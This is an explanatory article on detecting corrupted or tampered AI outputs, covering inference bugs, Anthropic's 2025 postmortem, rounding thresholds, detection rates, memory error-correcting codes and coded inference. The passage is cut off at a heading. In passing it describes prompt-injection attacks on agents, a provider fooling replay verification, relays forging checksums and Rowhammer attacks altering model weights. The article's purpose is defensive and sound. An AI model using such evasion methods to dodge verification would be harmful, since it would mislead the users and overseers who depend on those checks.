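# Detecting corrupted or tampered outputs of AI systems

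## Corrupted, tampered and wrong outputs, and what a detector decides

An AI system such as a chatbot produces each answer through a long calculation on machines the user never sees. Faulty hardware or a software bug can change the answer without raising an error. A provider can secretly run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, and anyone who handles the text on its way to the user can edit it. The checks that catch such changes come from coding theory, chip design, statistics and cryptography.

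An output is *faithful* if the specified model, with the specified input and settings, would have produced it, apart from harmless rounding differences. It is *corrupted* if an accident made it unfaithful, and *tampered* if somebody made it unfaithful on purpose, perhaps while trying to avoid detection. Faithfulness doesn't depend on whether the output is true. Every check compares the output with a *reference*, which can be a checksum (a short value computed from data and used later to check that the data hasn't changed), a second run of the same calculation, a trusted copy of the model, a collection of past outputs or a signature.

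### The path of an answer

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training. They are stored in a file and loaded into the memory of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. Outputs can go wrong at this stage if a memory cell flips a bit or the provider loads a *quantized* copy, which keeps each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of 16 and costs less to run. Outsiders often cannot tell whether the cause was an accident or a choice to save money. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites evaluations of companies that served the open model Kimi K2, where some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation in how the model called tools. Either a bug or a cheaper copy could explain the difference.

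The user's text is then split into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) divides the processing that follows into two phases. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt, stores intermediate results in the key-value cache, and produces the first token. During decoding, it produces one token at a time, using each new token as input for the next. Nearly all of this is matrix multiplication, in which the GPU multiplies weights by the previous layer's outputs and adds up thousands of products for each result.

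The damage from a flipped bit depends on where it lands. Huang and colleagues deliberately flipped single bits in three open models doing 13 tasks. An error in a computed value affects one pass through the model, and if the current token is unaffected, later ones usually are too. An error in a weight affects every pass. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, flips during prefill cut average accuracy from 42.43% to 40.18% when they hit a computed value and to 38.23% when they hit a weight. Every run included a fault, so these figures measure how much harm a fault does, not how often chips produce one. Large data-centre operators treat *silent data corruption*, in which a computation returns a wrong result without any error message, as a risk to whole fleets of AI chips, according to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (Napolean, Srivastava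 and Periathambi, 2026).

At the end of each pass, the model produces a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A separate piece of code, the sampler, turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token. *Temperature* controls how random the draw is (at 0, the sampler always picks the most probable token). *Top-k* limits the draw to the k most probable tokens, and *top-p* limits it to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to p. A bug in the sampler can corrupt the output even when the logits are correct. OpenAI found such a bug in Codex, its programming assistant, in October 2025. Answers switched to another language mid-sentence, which *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) estimates happened in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

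Finally, software turns the tokens back into text and sends it over a network. The text sometimes goes through a *relay*, a service between the user and the provider that can read and change what passes through it.

Software bugs can occur anywhere along this path. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts 929 bugs from five programs that run language models into 28 root causes. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers only silent bugs in the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang. Among 70 resolved cases, 30.6% of the causes lay in the serving engine, 25.5% in the code that defines the model, 24.5% in low-level GPU routines and 19.4% in numerical precision. Because the causes are spread so evenly, a check on one stage leaves most of the others unprotected.

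### Faithful outputs and correct ones

Napolean and colleagues ran an experiment that separates the two properties neatly. They gave 60 medical exam questions to OpenBioLLM, a model tuned for medicine, and it got 43 right. The 17 wrong answers came from sound hardware and sound software, so they were faithful and false. The experimenters then repeated the 43 good questions while flipping one bit in a running sum inside the model. Flips in the lower 24 of the 32 bits changed nothing. Flips in the top eight changed the text in 84.9% of 86 trials, yet the chosen answer became wrong in only 5.8%. Most of the corrupted outputs, in other words, still had the right answer in them. (The 5.8% rests on five trials, with a 95% interval of 2.5% to 12.9%, and the model gives its answer letter early, before damage has had time to build up.)

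Corruption can also produce text that reads well but is wrong. Gu and colleagues give the example of a sandwich order that totals $29. A trusted implementation of the model got the right answer. Under vLLM, the same model's working looked just as tidy, but it counted $15 for items that cost $3 and $2 and arrived at $100. The cause was a bug in how vLLM limited which earlier tokens each layer could use. The bug lowered accuracy on one standard benchmark by nearly 30% without producing an error message, and developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

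The problem gets worse when a model acts as an agent, calling tools and using their results. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, ran more than 4,300 agent tasks with two flipped bits in one weight. Some failures were obvious, such as a model repeating a single token until it hit its length limit. In other runs, the agent noticed that a malformed command had failed and reissued it correctly. In a few runs, the output stayed fluent and well-formed, but the agent acted on a wrong number. One fault raised the success rate of attacks that hide instructions in the agent's data from 31% to 43%, while the agent's score on its ordinary tasks rose from 56% to 58%. Anyone monitoring only task performance would have thought the model had improved slightly. Rubey and colleagues picked that fault because it had already caused a security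 failure, so it shows only that such faults exist. Averaged over random faults, attack success changed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

The available checks test different properties, and a pass from one of them is easy to over-read.

| Check | What a pass supports | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Parity codes and checksums on stored data | The data have not changed by accident since someone computed the code | Data that were wrong from the start |
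| Checksums carried through a matrix multiplication | The product is right for these inputs | Wrong weights, a faulty sampler |
| Repeated computation | Two runs agree | A bug or a wrong model common to both runs |
| Replay on a trusted copy of the model | The text fits the model | Invented text, if the replay does not cover sampling |
| Statistical tests on many outputs | The service as a whole behaves like the reference | Rare, isolated corruption |
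| Anomaly detection | The output or internal state resembles past sound ones | Errors that look ordinary |
| Signatures | Nobody has changed the text since signing | Anything that went wrong before signing |
| Attestation (hardware signs a statement of which program it runs) and proofs | The stated program ran | Bugs in that program |
| Comparison between models | Several models give the same answer | Mistakes that the models share |

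Only comparison between models bears directly on whether an output is true, and agreement between models is weak evidence that it is. The other methods test faithfulness, usually only part of it. Karvonen and colleagues give an example. Some replay schemes compare a compressed record of the model's internal values with a recomputed one. A dishonest provider could write any text, run the right model over it and send the resulting record. The provider would pass, because the record shows only that the model could have read the text, not that it wrote it.

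### Three bugs at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, three unrelated bugs degraded the answers of Claude, Anthropic's model family. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how corrupted outputs reach users and how long this can continue.

On 5 August Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sharply increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share of misrouted requests peaked at 0.18%. Routing was "sticky", so a user sent to the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message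 misrouted.

A configuration error on 25 August, on servers with Google's TPU chips, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context. Its effects were more visible: Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, and code contained obvious syntax errors. The error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In its first notice, which the blogger Simon Willison quoted, the company reported that Opus 4.1 was affected for 56.5 hours.

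The remaining bug was in the sampler. Claude computed token probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the TPU compiler ran some operations in 32 bits for speed. As a result, operations sometimes identified different tokens as the most probable, and the sampler excluded the token it should have favored. Engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed another bug. A fast, approximate version of top-k sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The confirmed damage was to Haiku 3.5. The routing error is the only bug for which Anthropic has published the share of requests affected.

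Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked like the usual grumbling. The public status page *Model output quality* (2025) acknowledged the routing error on 9 September, five weeks after it began. Several things slowed Anthropic down. The bugs overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the bad conversations. The company's evaluations did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

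A routing error that affects few requests can be hard to detect from an evaluation score. Suppose a model scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance alone typically moves that score by about 1.3 percentage points (one standard error). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, eight questions are misrouted, and even if the model fails all eight, the score falls by only 0.8 points. An evaluation that bypasses the production load balancer would not be exposed to the routing error.

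Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters before deployment, built evaluations that better distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live service. It also replaced approximate top-k with the exact operation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic tests of single pieces of code. His criticism seems largely right. An evaluation measures whether answers are correct, so it will miss a good deal of corruption if the model recovers from its slips. A unit test that compares the fast top-k with the exact one measures faithfulness at a single step, before the model can recover. However, this bug came and went depending on unrelated operations around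 it and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so a test in isolation might have missed it.

A later episode shows that whether an output is faithful can depend on how faithfulness is defined. In March and April 2026, users again found that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, and an instruction to be brief. The service that runs the models was working as intended, and its outputs were faithful to the input it received, so a check on the model servers would have passed them all. But because of the deletion bug, that input was not what the product's designers meant to send.

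### Rounding, and why a check needs a threshold

The definition of a faithful output allows for harmless rounding, and that small allowance causes a lot of difficulty. Computers store most non-whole numbers in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits. The 16-bit format bf16, common in language models, keeps between two and three decimal digits. Every addition rounds its result to what the format can hold, so the order of additions matters. A thread titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum gives an extreme case:

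(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the usual 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 10²⁰ lie 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect and the subtraction then leaves nothing.

A GPU adds up thousands of products for each entry of a matrix, and the order can change with the chip, the software version and the number of requests the server is processing together. Because of rounding, the order affects the sum, so two honest runs can end with slightly different logits. They usually still produce the same token, but when two tokens are nearly tied, the difference can change which one is chosen. Each token affects the next, so the rest of the answer may then differ too. This is one reason hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which is the starting point of Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

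A check that requires identical results would keep flagging honest providers, so Karvonen and colleagues use a statistical test instead. The specification fixes the model, its weights, the numerical precision, the sampling settings and the random seed. The verifier computes a score S for how far a batch of outputs differs from what a trusted copy would have produced, and raises an alarm if S exceeds a threshold τ. To choose τ, the verifier first collects scores from runs known to be honest on every type of acceptable hardware.

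That last choice makes small deviations harder to detect, because more varied honest runs widen the range of scores that must pass. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested, pooling runs from different GPUs made it hard to notice that the provider had set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0. When a different inference program ran the same model, its largest deviations were comparable to those from quantizing the key-value cache to 8 bits, and they left it out of the honest pool. Whether that program was "wrong" depends on how much difference is tolerable, which someone has to decide without a formula.

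Gu and colleagues deal with rounding by measuring it. They run the reference program twice, in low precision (result X_R) and in full precision (Y_R), and the suspect program once in low precision (X_T). They then compute

R = ‖X_T − Y_R‖ / (‖X_R − Y_R‖ + ε),

where the bars denote the overall size of a difference and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If R is near 1, the suspect program strays no further from the full-precision result than honest rounding does. A persistent jump in R points to a bug. Whole-number arithmetic avoids the issue: some quantized models multiply 8-bit integers, whose products and sums are exact, and Napolean and colleagues can check those multiplications without any tolerance for rounding.

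### Detection rates, false alarms and rare faults

At a given threshold, a detector's *detection rate* is the share of corrupted or tampered outputs that it flags, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

*TrainSDC* (2026) reports detection and false-positive rates for a detector of silent data corruption during language model training. The detector caught 861 of 1,209 injected faults (71%) in a small Llama model and 760 of 1,209 (63%) in a small Qwen model, and raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean training steps. The detection rates depend on the mix of faults injected. In the Llama model, the detector caught 43% of faults that altered 10 values and 86% of those that altered 100,000. The false-positive rate is also uncertain, since one alarm in 1,628 steps is an observed rate of about 0.06% but is compatible with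 a true rate of about 0.3%.

To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers often use the *AUC*, the probability that a detector gives a random bad case a higher score than a random good one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. A high AUC can still be misleading. For example, a detector that scores every bad output above 99% of the good ones but below the remaining 1% has an AUC of 0.99, yet it catches nothing at any false-positive rate under 1%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore report AUC at a false-positive rate of 1%, where a user might actually run the detector.

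When corruption is rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 100 of 10 million outputs are corrupted, and that a detector has a detection rate of 99% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 99 of the corrupted outputs and 99,999 of the 9,999,900 sound ones, so only about one in every 1,011 flagged outputs is corrupted.

In general, if a fraction π of outputs is bad, D is the detection rate and F the false-positive rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

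πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

With the same detector, 95% of alarms would be real if π were 16%, the level in Anthropic's worst hour, and 44% would be real if π were 0.8%, the level when that bug started. For half of the alarms to be real in the rare case, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000. To be reasonably confident of having reached that rate, a developer would need about 300,000 clean runs without a single alarm.

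Running a second test on the flagged outputs helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would keep 98 of the 99 real alarms and only about 1,000 of the false ones. Pooling evidence across outputs also helps, but only against persistent faults. A verifier can combine the traces that a wrong model or a broken sampler leaves in thousands of answers, but a transient bit flip may affect only one answer.

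### Detection, location and correction

At best, an alarm shows that an output is bad. Finding which part of the system went wrong (*location*) and working out what the output should have been (*correction*) are separate problems. Symptoms are a poor guide to location because different faults can produce similar ones. A configuration error at Anthropic and a sampler bug at OpenAI both produced text that suddenly switched language, and Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model drift from English into Chinese after they flipped a single bit.

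Locating a fault takes more information than detecting it. OpenAI's engineers extended Codex's feedback command so that they could trace a user's complaint to the machine that had produced the answer. They also tested each hardware type separately, then removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. Gu and colleagues automate the search for bugs in the model's code. Their system compares the internal values of a suspect program with those of a trusted one and looks for the earliest component where the values diverge and stay different. It correctly identified the source of the bug on its first attempt in 80% of benchmark cases, at a cost of about $30 per case. However, it needs a trusted program for comparison, which a new model may not have.

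An error can sometimes be corrected without first being located. Napolean and colleagues can locate and repair a wrong number in a matrix, but redoing the whole multiplication was faster in every configuration they measured. Anthropic could not reproduce the top-k bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there anyway.

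## Parity codes and why correction needs more redundancy than detection

The smallest check on stored data is a single extra bit. For example, the four-bit word 1011 contains three 1s, so the memory appends another 1 to make the count even and stores 10111. When a program later reads the word, the hardware counts the 1s again. If one, three or five bits have flipped, the count is odd and the hardware reports an error. Two or four flips leave the count even, so the damaged word passes the check. If a fault sets all five bits at random, the result passes half the time.

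A single *parity bit* can't show which bit changed. Suppose every stored word has an even number of 1s, and the hardware reads 10011. Flipping any one of the five bits would make the number of 1s even, so there are five candidates for the stored word and no way to tell which is right.

Parity is more useful when a bit is missing from a known position. If the cell that holds the third bit is known to have failed, the hardware reads 10?11, and the missing bit must be 1 to make the number of 1s even. Coding theorists call a missing value in a known position an *erasure* and a wrong value in an unknown position an *error*. A single parity bit can recover one erasure but can't correct any errors.

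### Hamming distance

The *Hamming distance* between two words of equal length is the number of positions in which they differ. For example, 10111 and 10010 are at distance 2. A code is a set of words that count as valid, and its distance, d, is the smallest Hamming distance between any two of them. A code with a single parity bit has d = 2. The distance determines how many errors a code can detect or correct.

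If any two valid words in a code differ in at least d bits, the code detects up to d − 1 flipped bits, because changing fewer than d bits of a valid word produces an invalid one.

A code whose valid words differ from each other in at least d positions can correct up to (d − 1)/2 errors, rounded down. To correct a damaged word, the decoder replaces it with the nearest valid one. After t flips, the damaged word differs from the original in t positions and from every other valid word in at least d − t. The original is sure to be nearest only if t is less than d − t, so t must be less than half of d.

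If any two valid words of a code differ in at least d positions, the code can recover up to d − 1 erasures, which are missing bits whose positions are known. Two valid words that both matched the surviving bits could differ only in the missing positions. There are at most d − 1 of those, too few to separate two valid words, so only one valid word can match.

A code can also handle E errors and S erasures together, provided that

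2E + S < d.

An error uses up twice as much distance as an erasure because the decoder has to find it as well as repair it. (A theorem about classifiers under attack contains the same factor of two.)

Copying is the simplest code. With two copies of a bit, the valid words are 00 and 11 and the minimum distance d is 2, so a disagreement reveals an error but not which copy is right. With three copies, d is 3, and a majority vote can correct one bad copy. In general, recovering the bit takes E + 1 copies if any E may be lost, and 2E + 1 if any E may be wrong. Three copies can detect any two errors if they are used only for detection, but a majority vote would accept two matching errors as the correct value.

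Copies also use more bits than correction requires. To correct one flip anywhere in a word of n bits, the check bits must distinguish n + 1 cases: no flip, or a flip in each of the n positions. Since r check bits can distinguish 2^r cases, 2^r must be at least n + 1. For 64 bits of data, this takes seven check bits, whereas keeping three copies would take 128 extra bits. Detecting a single flip takes only one extra bit, however long the word is.

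### A memory code that corrects one flip

Computer memory often uses a code of distance 4, which corrects any single bit flip and detects any double flip. Engineers call it SECDED, for "single error correction, double error detection". The short word 1011 can illustrate how it works.

Number the bits of the stored word from 1 to 8 and put the data in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 are check bits, and each makes the count of 1s even in its own group:

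- group A: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- group B: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- group C: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

Bit 8 makes the number of 1s even across the whole word, so the memory stores 01100110. On reading, the decoder recounts the 1s in each group and adds 1 to a total if group A fails, 2 if B fails and 4 if C fails. If exactly one of the first seven bits has flipped, the total is that bit's position.

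| Bits flipped | Groups that fail | Count over the whole word | What the decoder does | Data returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Even | Nothing | 1011 |
| 5 | A and C (1 + 4 = 5) | Odd | Flips bit 5 back | 1011 |
| 5 and 6 | A and B (1 + 2 = 3) | Even | Raises an alarm | None |
| 5, 6 and 7 | C (4) | Odd | Flips bit 4 | 1100 |

The last row is a *miscorrection*. Three flips produce the same pattern as a single flip in bit 4, so the decoder flips bit 4, which was correct, and returns data with three of its four bits wrong. The hardware logs only a routine corrected error. Every triple flip in this small code is miscorrected, but in longer codes some triple flips point to a position that doesn't exist, so the decoder can detect them.

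The same eight check bits would detect every triple flip if the decoder never tried to correct anything. But then the program would stop whenever one bit flipped, and single flips are by far the most common. If each bit of a 72-bit word (64 data bits and eight check bits) has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between two reads, independently of the others, then about one word in 14,000 has a single flip, one in 390 million has two, and one in 17 trillion has three. At those rates, correcting single flips is clearly worth giving up guaranteed detection of triple flips.

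Error correction adds moderate runtime overhead. According to the textbook chapter *Robust AI*, it uses 12–25% more memory bandwidth. On NVIDIA's workstation GPUs, the check bits seem to take up 2 bytes for every 32 bytes of data, or 6.25%.

### Flips that come together

The figure of one in 17 trillion holds only if bits flip independently. A single event, such as a particle strike or a bad connection, can cause a *burst*, which is damage to a run of neighbouring bits. If one event can flip three neighbouring bits, triple flips become about as common as such events, and a code that corrects one flip will sometimes miscorrect them.

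Engineers can rearrange the bits so that a burst is spread across several words as separate errors. A memory that *interleaves* eight words stores the first bits of all eight side by side, then the second bits, and so on. A burst of eight neighbouring bits then hits each word once, and the code corrects all eight flips. Where detection is enough, engineers can use a cyclic redundancy check, the longer checksum that network hardware attaches to packets. It detects every burst no longer than the checksum. Both methods depend on the designer correctly predicting the pattern of errors.

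An attacker can cause memory errors that no designer planned for. In a *Rowhammer* attack, a program accesses some parts of memory so rapidly that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring parts, which the program may have no right to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated such flips on the memory of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud companies also rent out. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GPUHammer attack used the flips to alter a model's weights and lower its accuracy. Error correction stopped that attack and the ones that followed it, and NVIDIA recommended switching it on as the main defence.

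Lin and colleagues then found a much stronger version of the attack. With error correction off, it caused about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models, compared with 16 to 758 in earlier work. In the memory they tested, 387 sixteen-byte words had two flips each, and another 2 words had three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the words with two flips and both words with three.

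Chance explains most of these double flips. If the flips counted on each GPU had landed at random, about 335 words would have contained two. So the flips cluster only slightly within words, and the code fails because there are so many of them. Background flips are so rare that two almost never occur in one word before the hardware repairs the first, but an attack raises the rate across the whole memory at once. The flips are still statistically correlated, since one flip makes it more likely that an attack is under way and that many more will follow.

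The team could test error correction only on the A6000, because the cloud provider of the other GPUs offered no way to turn it on. On the A6000, the attack caused a detected but uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one left the GPU unusable until a reset. The attack also caused triple bit flips, which the memory miscorrected without raising an alarm. Even the detected errors did some harm, because the GPU kept running briefly after the alarm and programs could still use the bad data. The team used these weaknesses to give its program privileges it should not have had.

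Lin and colleagues infer from earlier analysis that every 16 bytes of data have one byte of check bits. This is too few for a complete SECDED code, because by the counting rule above, 128 bits of data need eight check bits to correct a single flip and a ninth to detect all double flips. Either some double flips go undetected or the real layout is different. A different layout would also change how many of the counted flips fall into one protected word.

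### Why a checksum needs a secret

Rowhammer attacks disturb memory cells without writing to them, so the check bits stay the same and no longer match the data. This mismatch can expose the attack. An attacker with ordinary write access leaves no mismatch, because the hardware computes new check bits for whatever is written.

A checksum that anyone can compute can't reveal tampering by an attacker who is able to replace the checksum too. To change 1011 into 0011 and still pass the parity check, the attacker changes the parity bit from 1 to 0. A longer checksum has the same weakness. Suppose a provider attaches a SHA-256 hash, a standard cryptographic checksum, to each answer. A relay that edits the answer can attach the hash of the edited text instead, and the user's check will pass.

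A checksum protects against tampering only if the attacker can't replace it. The user can fetch it over a separate channel that the attacker doesn't control, or the provider can use a method that requires a secret key, such as a keyed signature. Even then, the attacker may be able to change the text without changing its checksum. Flipping two bits is enough to get past a parity bit, and a cyclic redundancy check is nearly as easy to satisfy. With a good cryptographic hash, nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same value.

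### Parity across GPUs

A code can also protect against the loss of a whole machine. Large language models run on several GPUs, each holding part of the key-value cache. Isolated bit flips in this cache do little damage. Huang and colleagues found that they lowered average accuracy by 0.23 to 0.78 points, depending on the model, and that the cache was generally more resilient than the weights. Losing part of the cache is more serious because the system then has to process the prompt again. For a 405-billion-parameter model and a million-token prompt, that can take 20 minutes on an eight-GPU server.

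*GhostServe* (Jayakody, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) stores parity for the cache in the server's ordinary memory. With two parity blocks for every eight blocks of data, this takes a quarter of the space of a full copy. The system treats each 16-bit floating-point number as a string of bits, which avoids rounding and makes the reconstruction exact. Of the codes it offers, plain parity restores the data of one lost GPU, a two-parity scheme restores the data of two, and Reed–Solomon codes, which also protect data on disks, restore the data of as many GPUs as there are parity blocks.

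All of this works only on erasures, where the system knows which GPU has failed. If a GPU stayed up and wrote wrong numbers into its cache, GhostServe would compute parity from those wrong numbers. Jayakody and colleagues also point out that plain parity doesn't protect against correlated failures in which two GPUs go down together.

### Parity across predictions

Computed results can go missing too, when a server is slow or has crashed. Suppose two servers apply a function F to the inputs X₁ and X₂. A third server could apply F to the sum X₁ + X₂ and act as a parity bit for the other two. If F is linear, then F(X₁ + X₂) = F(X₁) + F(X₂), and subtraction recovers whichever result is missing. Take F(X) = 2X with inputs 3 and 5. The third server returns 16, and subtracting the known result 6 gives 10, which is right. (Checksums on matrix products rely on the same property.)

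The method fails when F is not linear. With F(X) = X² and the same inputs, the third server returns 64. Subtracting 9 gives 55 instead of the missing result, 25. The difference of 30 is the cross term 2X₁X₂. Neural networks alternate linear steps, such as matrix multiplication, with non-linear ones, such as replacing every negative number with zero, so a plain parity query generally gives a wrong answer.

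Kosaian, Rashmi and Venkataraman (2019), in *Parity Models*, got around this by training a different network, called a parity model, for the third server. Its input is the sum of the queries (for images, the sum of the pixel values), and its training target is the sum of the original model's predictions. If a prediction is missing, the system subtracts the available ones from the parity model's output. One parity model can serve two, three or four ordinary servers, so it adds between a quarter and a half more hardware.

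With groups of two, the reconstructed predictions on image and speech recognition tasks were at most 6.5% less accurate than the real ones would have been. Larger groups need fewer extra queries but give less accurate reconstructions, because each parity query combines more inputs. When up to a tenth of predictions were missing on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, overall accuracy fell by at most 0.4% with groups of two and 4.1% with groups of four. Returning a default answer instead lowered accuracy by more than 8.3%. The loss was larger on tasks with finer outputs. In a test where the model draws a box around a bird, the average overlap with the correct box dropped from 0.945 to 0.674.

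Parity models were designed to handle late predictions, and the system uses a reconstruction only when a prediction fails to arrive. In principle, one could detect wrong predictions by comparing the parity model's output with the sum of the predictions, but the parity model's own error would hide any corruption of similar size.

### Coded inference with wrong workers

*ApproxIFER* (Soleymani, Mahdavifar and colleagues, 2021) presents a code that tolerates wrong predictions as well as missing ones and needs no extra training. The system fits a curve through a batch of K queries and picks new points along it, each a blend of the original queries. Each server, or *worker*, runs the ordinary model on one of these blended queries. The system then fits a second curve through the workers' outputs and reads off its values at the positions of the original queries.

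If answers can only go missing, K + S workers are enough to tolerate S missing ones. If E answers can be wrong, the code needs 2K + 2E workers, while copying each query and taking a majority vote needs (2E + 1)K. For a batch of 12 queries the difference grows quickly:

| Wrong workers to tolerate | Workers with the code | Workers with copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 36 |
| 2 | 28 | 60 |
| 3 | 30 | 84 |

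Tolerating each further wrong worker requires two extra workers, and each further missing worker requires one, consistent with the rule 2E + S < d. The code's advantage over copying depends on batching queries. With a single query and one wrong worker, the code needs four workers, one more than copying.

To find the wrong workers, the system adapts a method from Reed–Solomon decoding. It looks for a polynomial that is zero at the position of every wrong worker. When the true curve and the returned outputs are both multiplied by this polynomial, the products agree at every worker's position, because both are zero where a worker is wrong. This gives linear equations that the system can solve without knowing in advance which workers are wrong. It repeats the calculation for each class the model can predict, uses a vote across the results to decide which workers to exclude, and fits the curve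 to the remaining outputs.

In tests with 12 queries and up to three wrong workers, accuracy fell by at most 6% on handwritten digits and by about 4% on two other image sets. The wrong workers were chosen at random and added random noise, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform against an attacker who picks the most damaging values. Majority voting over copies would have lost no accuracy. Every worker here receives a blended query, so every output is an approximation even when no worker fails, whereas a parity-model system leaves the ordinary predictions unchanged when everything works. With eight queries and one missing worker, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 12% to 16% for five larger networks.

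Some later work avoids this loss by coding only the linear parts of a network. *CoCoI* (Liu, Huang and Tang, 2025) splits up the convolutional layers of image networks, which are linear, and reports response times up to 34.2% shorter when devices were slow or failed. Rounding complicates any code that has to identify which workers returned wrong results. *On Securing Berrut Approximated Coded Computing Through Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2025) models each returned result as the true value plus rounding noise, with an attacker's change added for some workers. A change smaller than the rounding noise would be very hard to trace to a particular worker.

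Older codes for polynomial functions recover results exactly, but only if a minimum number of workers respond. Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, give an example with 20 workers in which recovery is exact if at least 13 respond, and the error rises sharply if fewer do. Their own method uses smooth curves, and its accuracy declines gradually as more workers fail to respond. With S of N workers missing, its error shrinks at least as fast as (S/N)³. In tests on networks as large as a vision transformer with about 80 million parameters, it was more accurate in nearly all configurations than the curve-fitting method on which ApproxIFER is based.

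In a sequel with the same main title, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026) handle workers that return wrong values without trying to identify them. The decoder fits a curve to all the outputs but penalizes bending, with strength λ, so a few extreme values can't pull the curve far. This smoothing also distorts the correct outputs, which adds an error of order λ^(3/4). The error from q wrong workers among N is limited to order (q/N)²/λ^(1/2). The two terms are equal when λ is (q/N)^(8/5), and the total error is then of order (q/N)^(6/5). If q stays the same, doubling N cuts this bound by a factor of about 2.3.

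If a fixed share of the workers return wrong values, adding more workers doesn't help. The decoded answer is a weighted sum of the returned values, with weights that add up to 1, so the q most heavily weighted of the N workers hold at least q/N of the weight. An attacker who controls those workers can always shift the answer by an amount proportional to that share. A decoder could avoid this by locating and excluding them, but that takes more computation. The time for ApproxIFER's search grows with the cube of the number of workers, while the smoothing method's time grows only in proportion to their number. Smoothing also doesn't alert the operator when a worker needs replacing.

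The guarantee assumes that the wrong values are bounded, that the operator knows the maximum number of wrong workers in advance, and that the function is smooth. Networks that replace negative numbers with zero don't strictly meet the smoothness condition. The only neural network in the experiments was LeNet-5, a small digit recognizer, and its error fell at least as fast as predicted.

All of these tests used networks that return a single prediction for each input. Text generation would be harder to protect with a parity code. The sum of two images is still a grid of pixel values, but a prompt is a list of token numbers, and adding two token numbers gives the number of an unrelated token. A system would have to blend the model's internal vectors instead, and the approximation error, like rounding error, could change the rest of the answer.

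## Checksums on matrix multiplication

Parity codes protect only numbers that are already stored. If a faulty chip multiplies 6 by 7 and gets 43, a parity code will preserve the 43, so catching the error requires checking the arithmetic.

### Faulty arithmetic in data centres

Google reported in 2021 that it had traced silent wrong results to manufacturing defects in processor cores, and Meta reported silent data corruption across its fleet the same year. According to *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026), both companies observed higher rates than software engineers expect.

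Those reports concerned ordinary processors, but silent data corruption also affects the chips that train language models. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was being trained, and Meta's report that it caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Meta was using about 16,000 GPUs, so its figure comes to roughly one interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours. The usual cause is a hidden defect that produces errors only under certain conditions or after long use, so a chip can pass its early tests and fail later.

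Such counts include only the corruption that somebody noticed. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) argues that they miss the most damaging kind, because a permanent fault can distort a model's weights without causing a crash or an unusual training loss. Silent corruption also recurs with new hardware. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta reports that the training-failure rate on its new AMD GPUs has more than halved from its peak, after engineers resolved several new kinds of failure, including silent data corruption.

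### Two routes to the same sum

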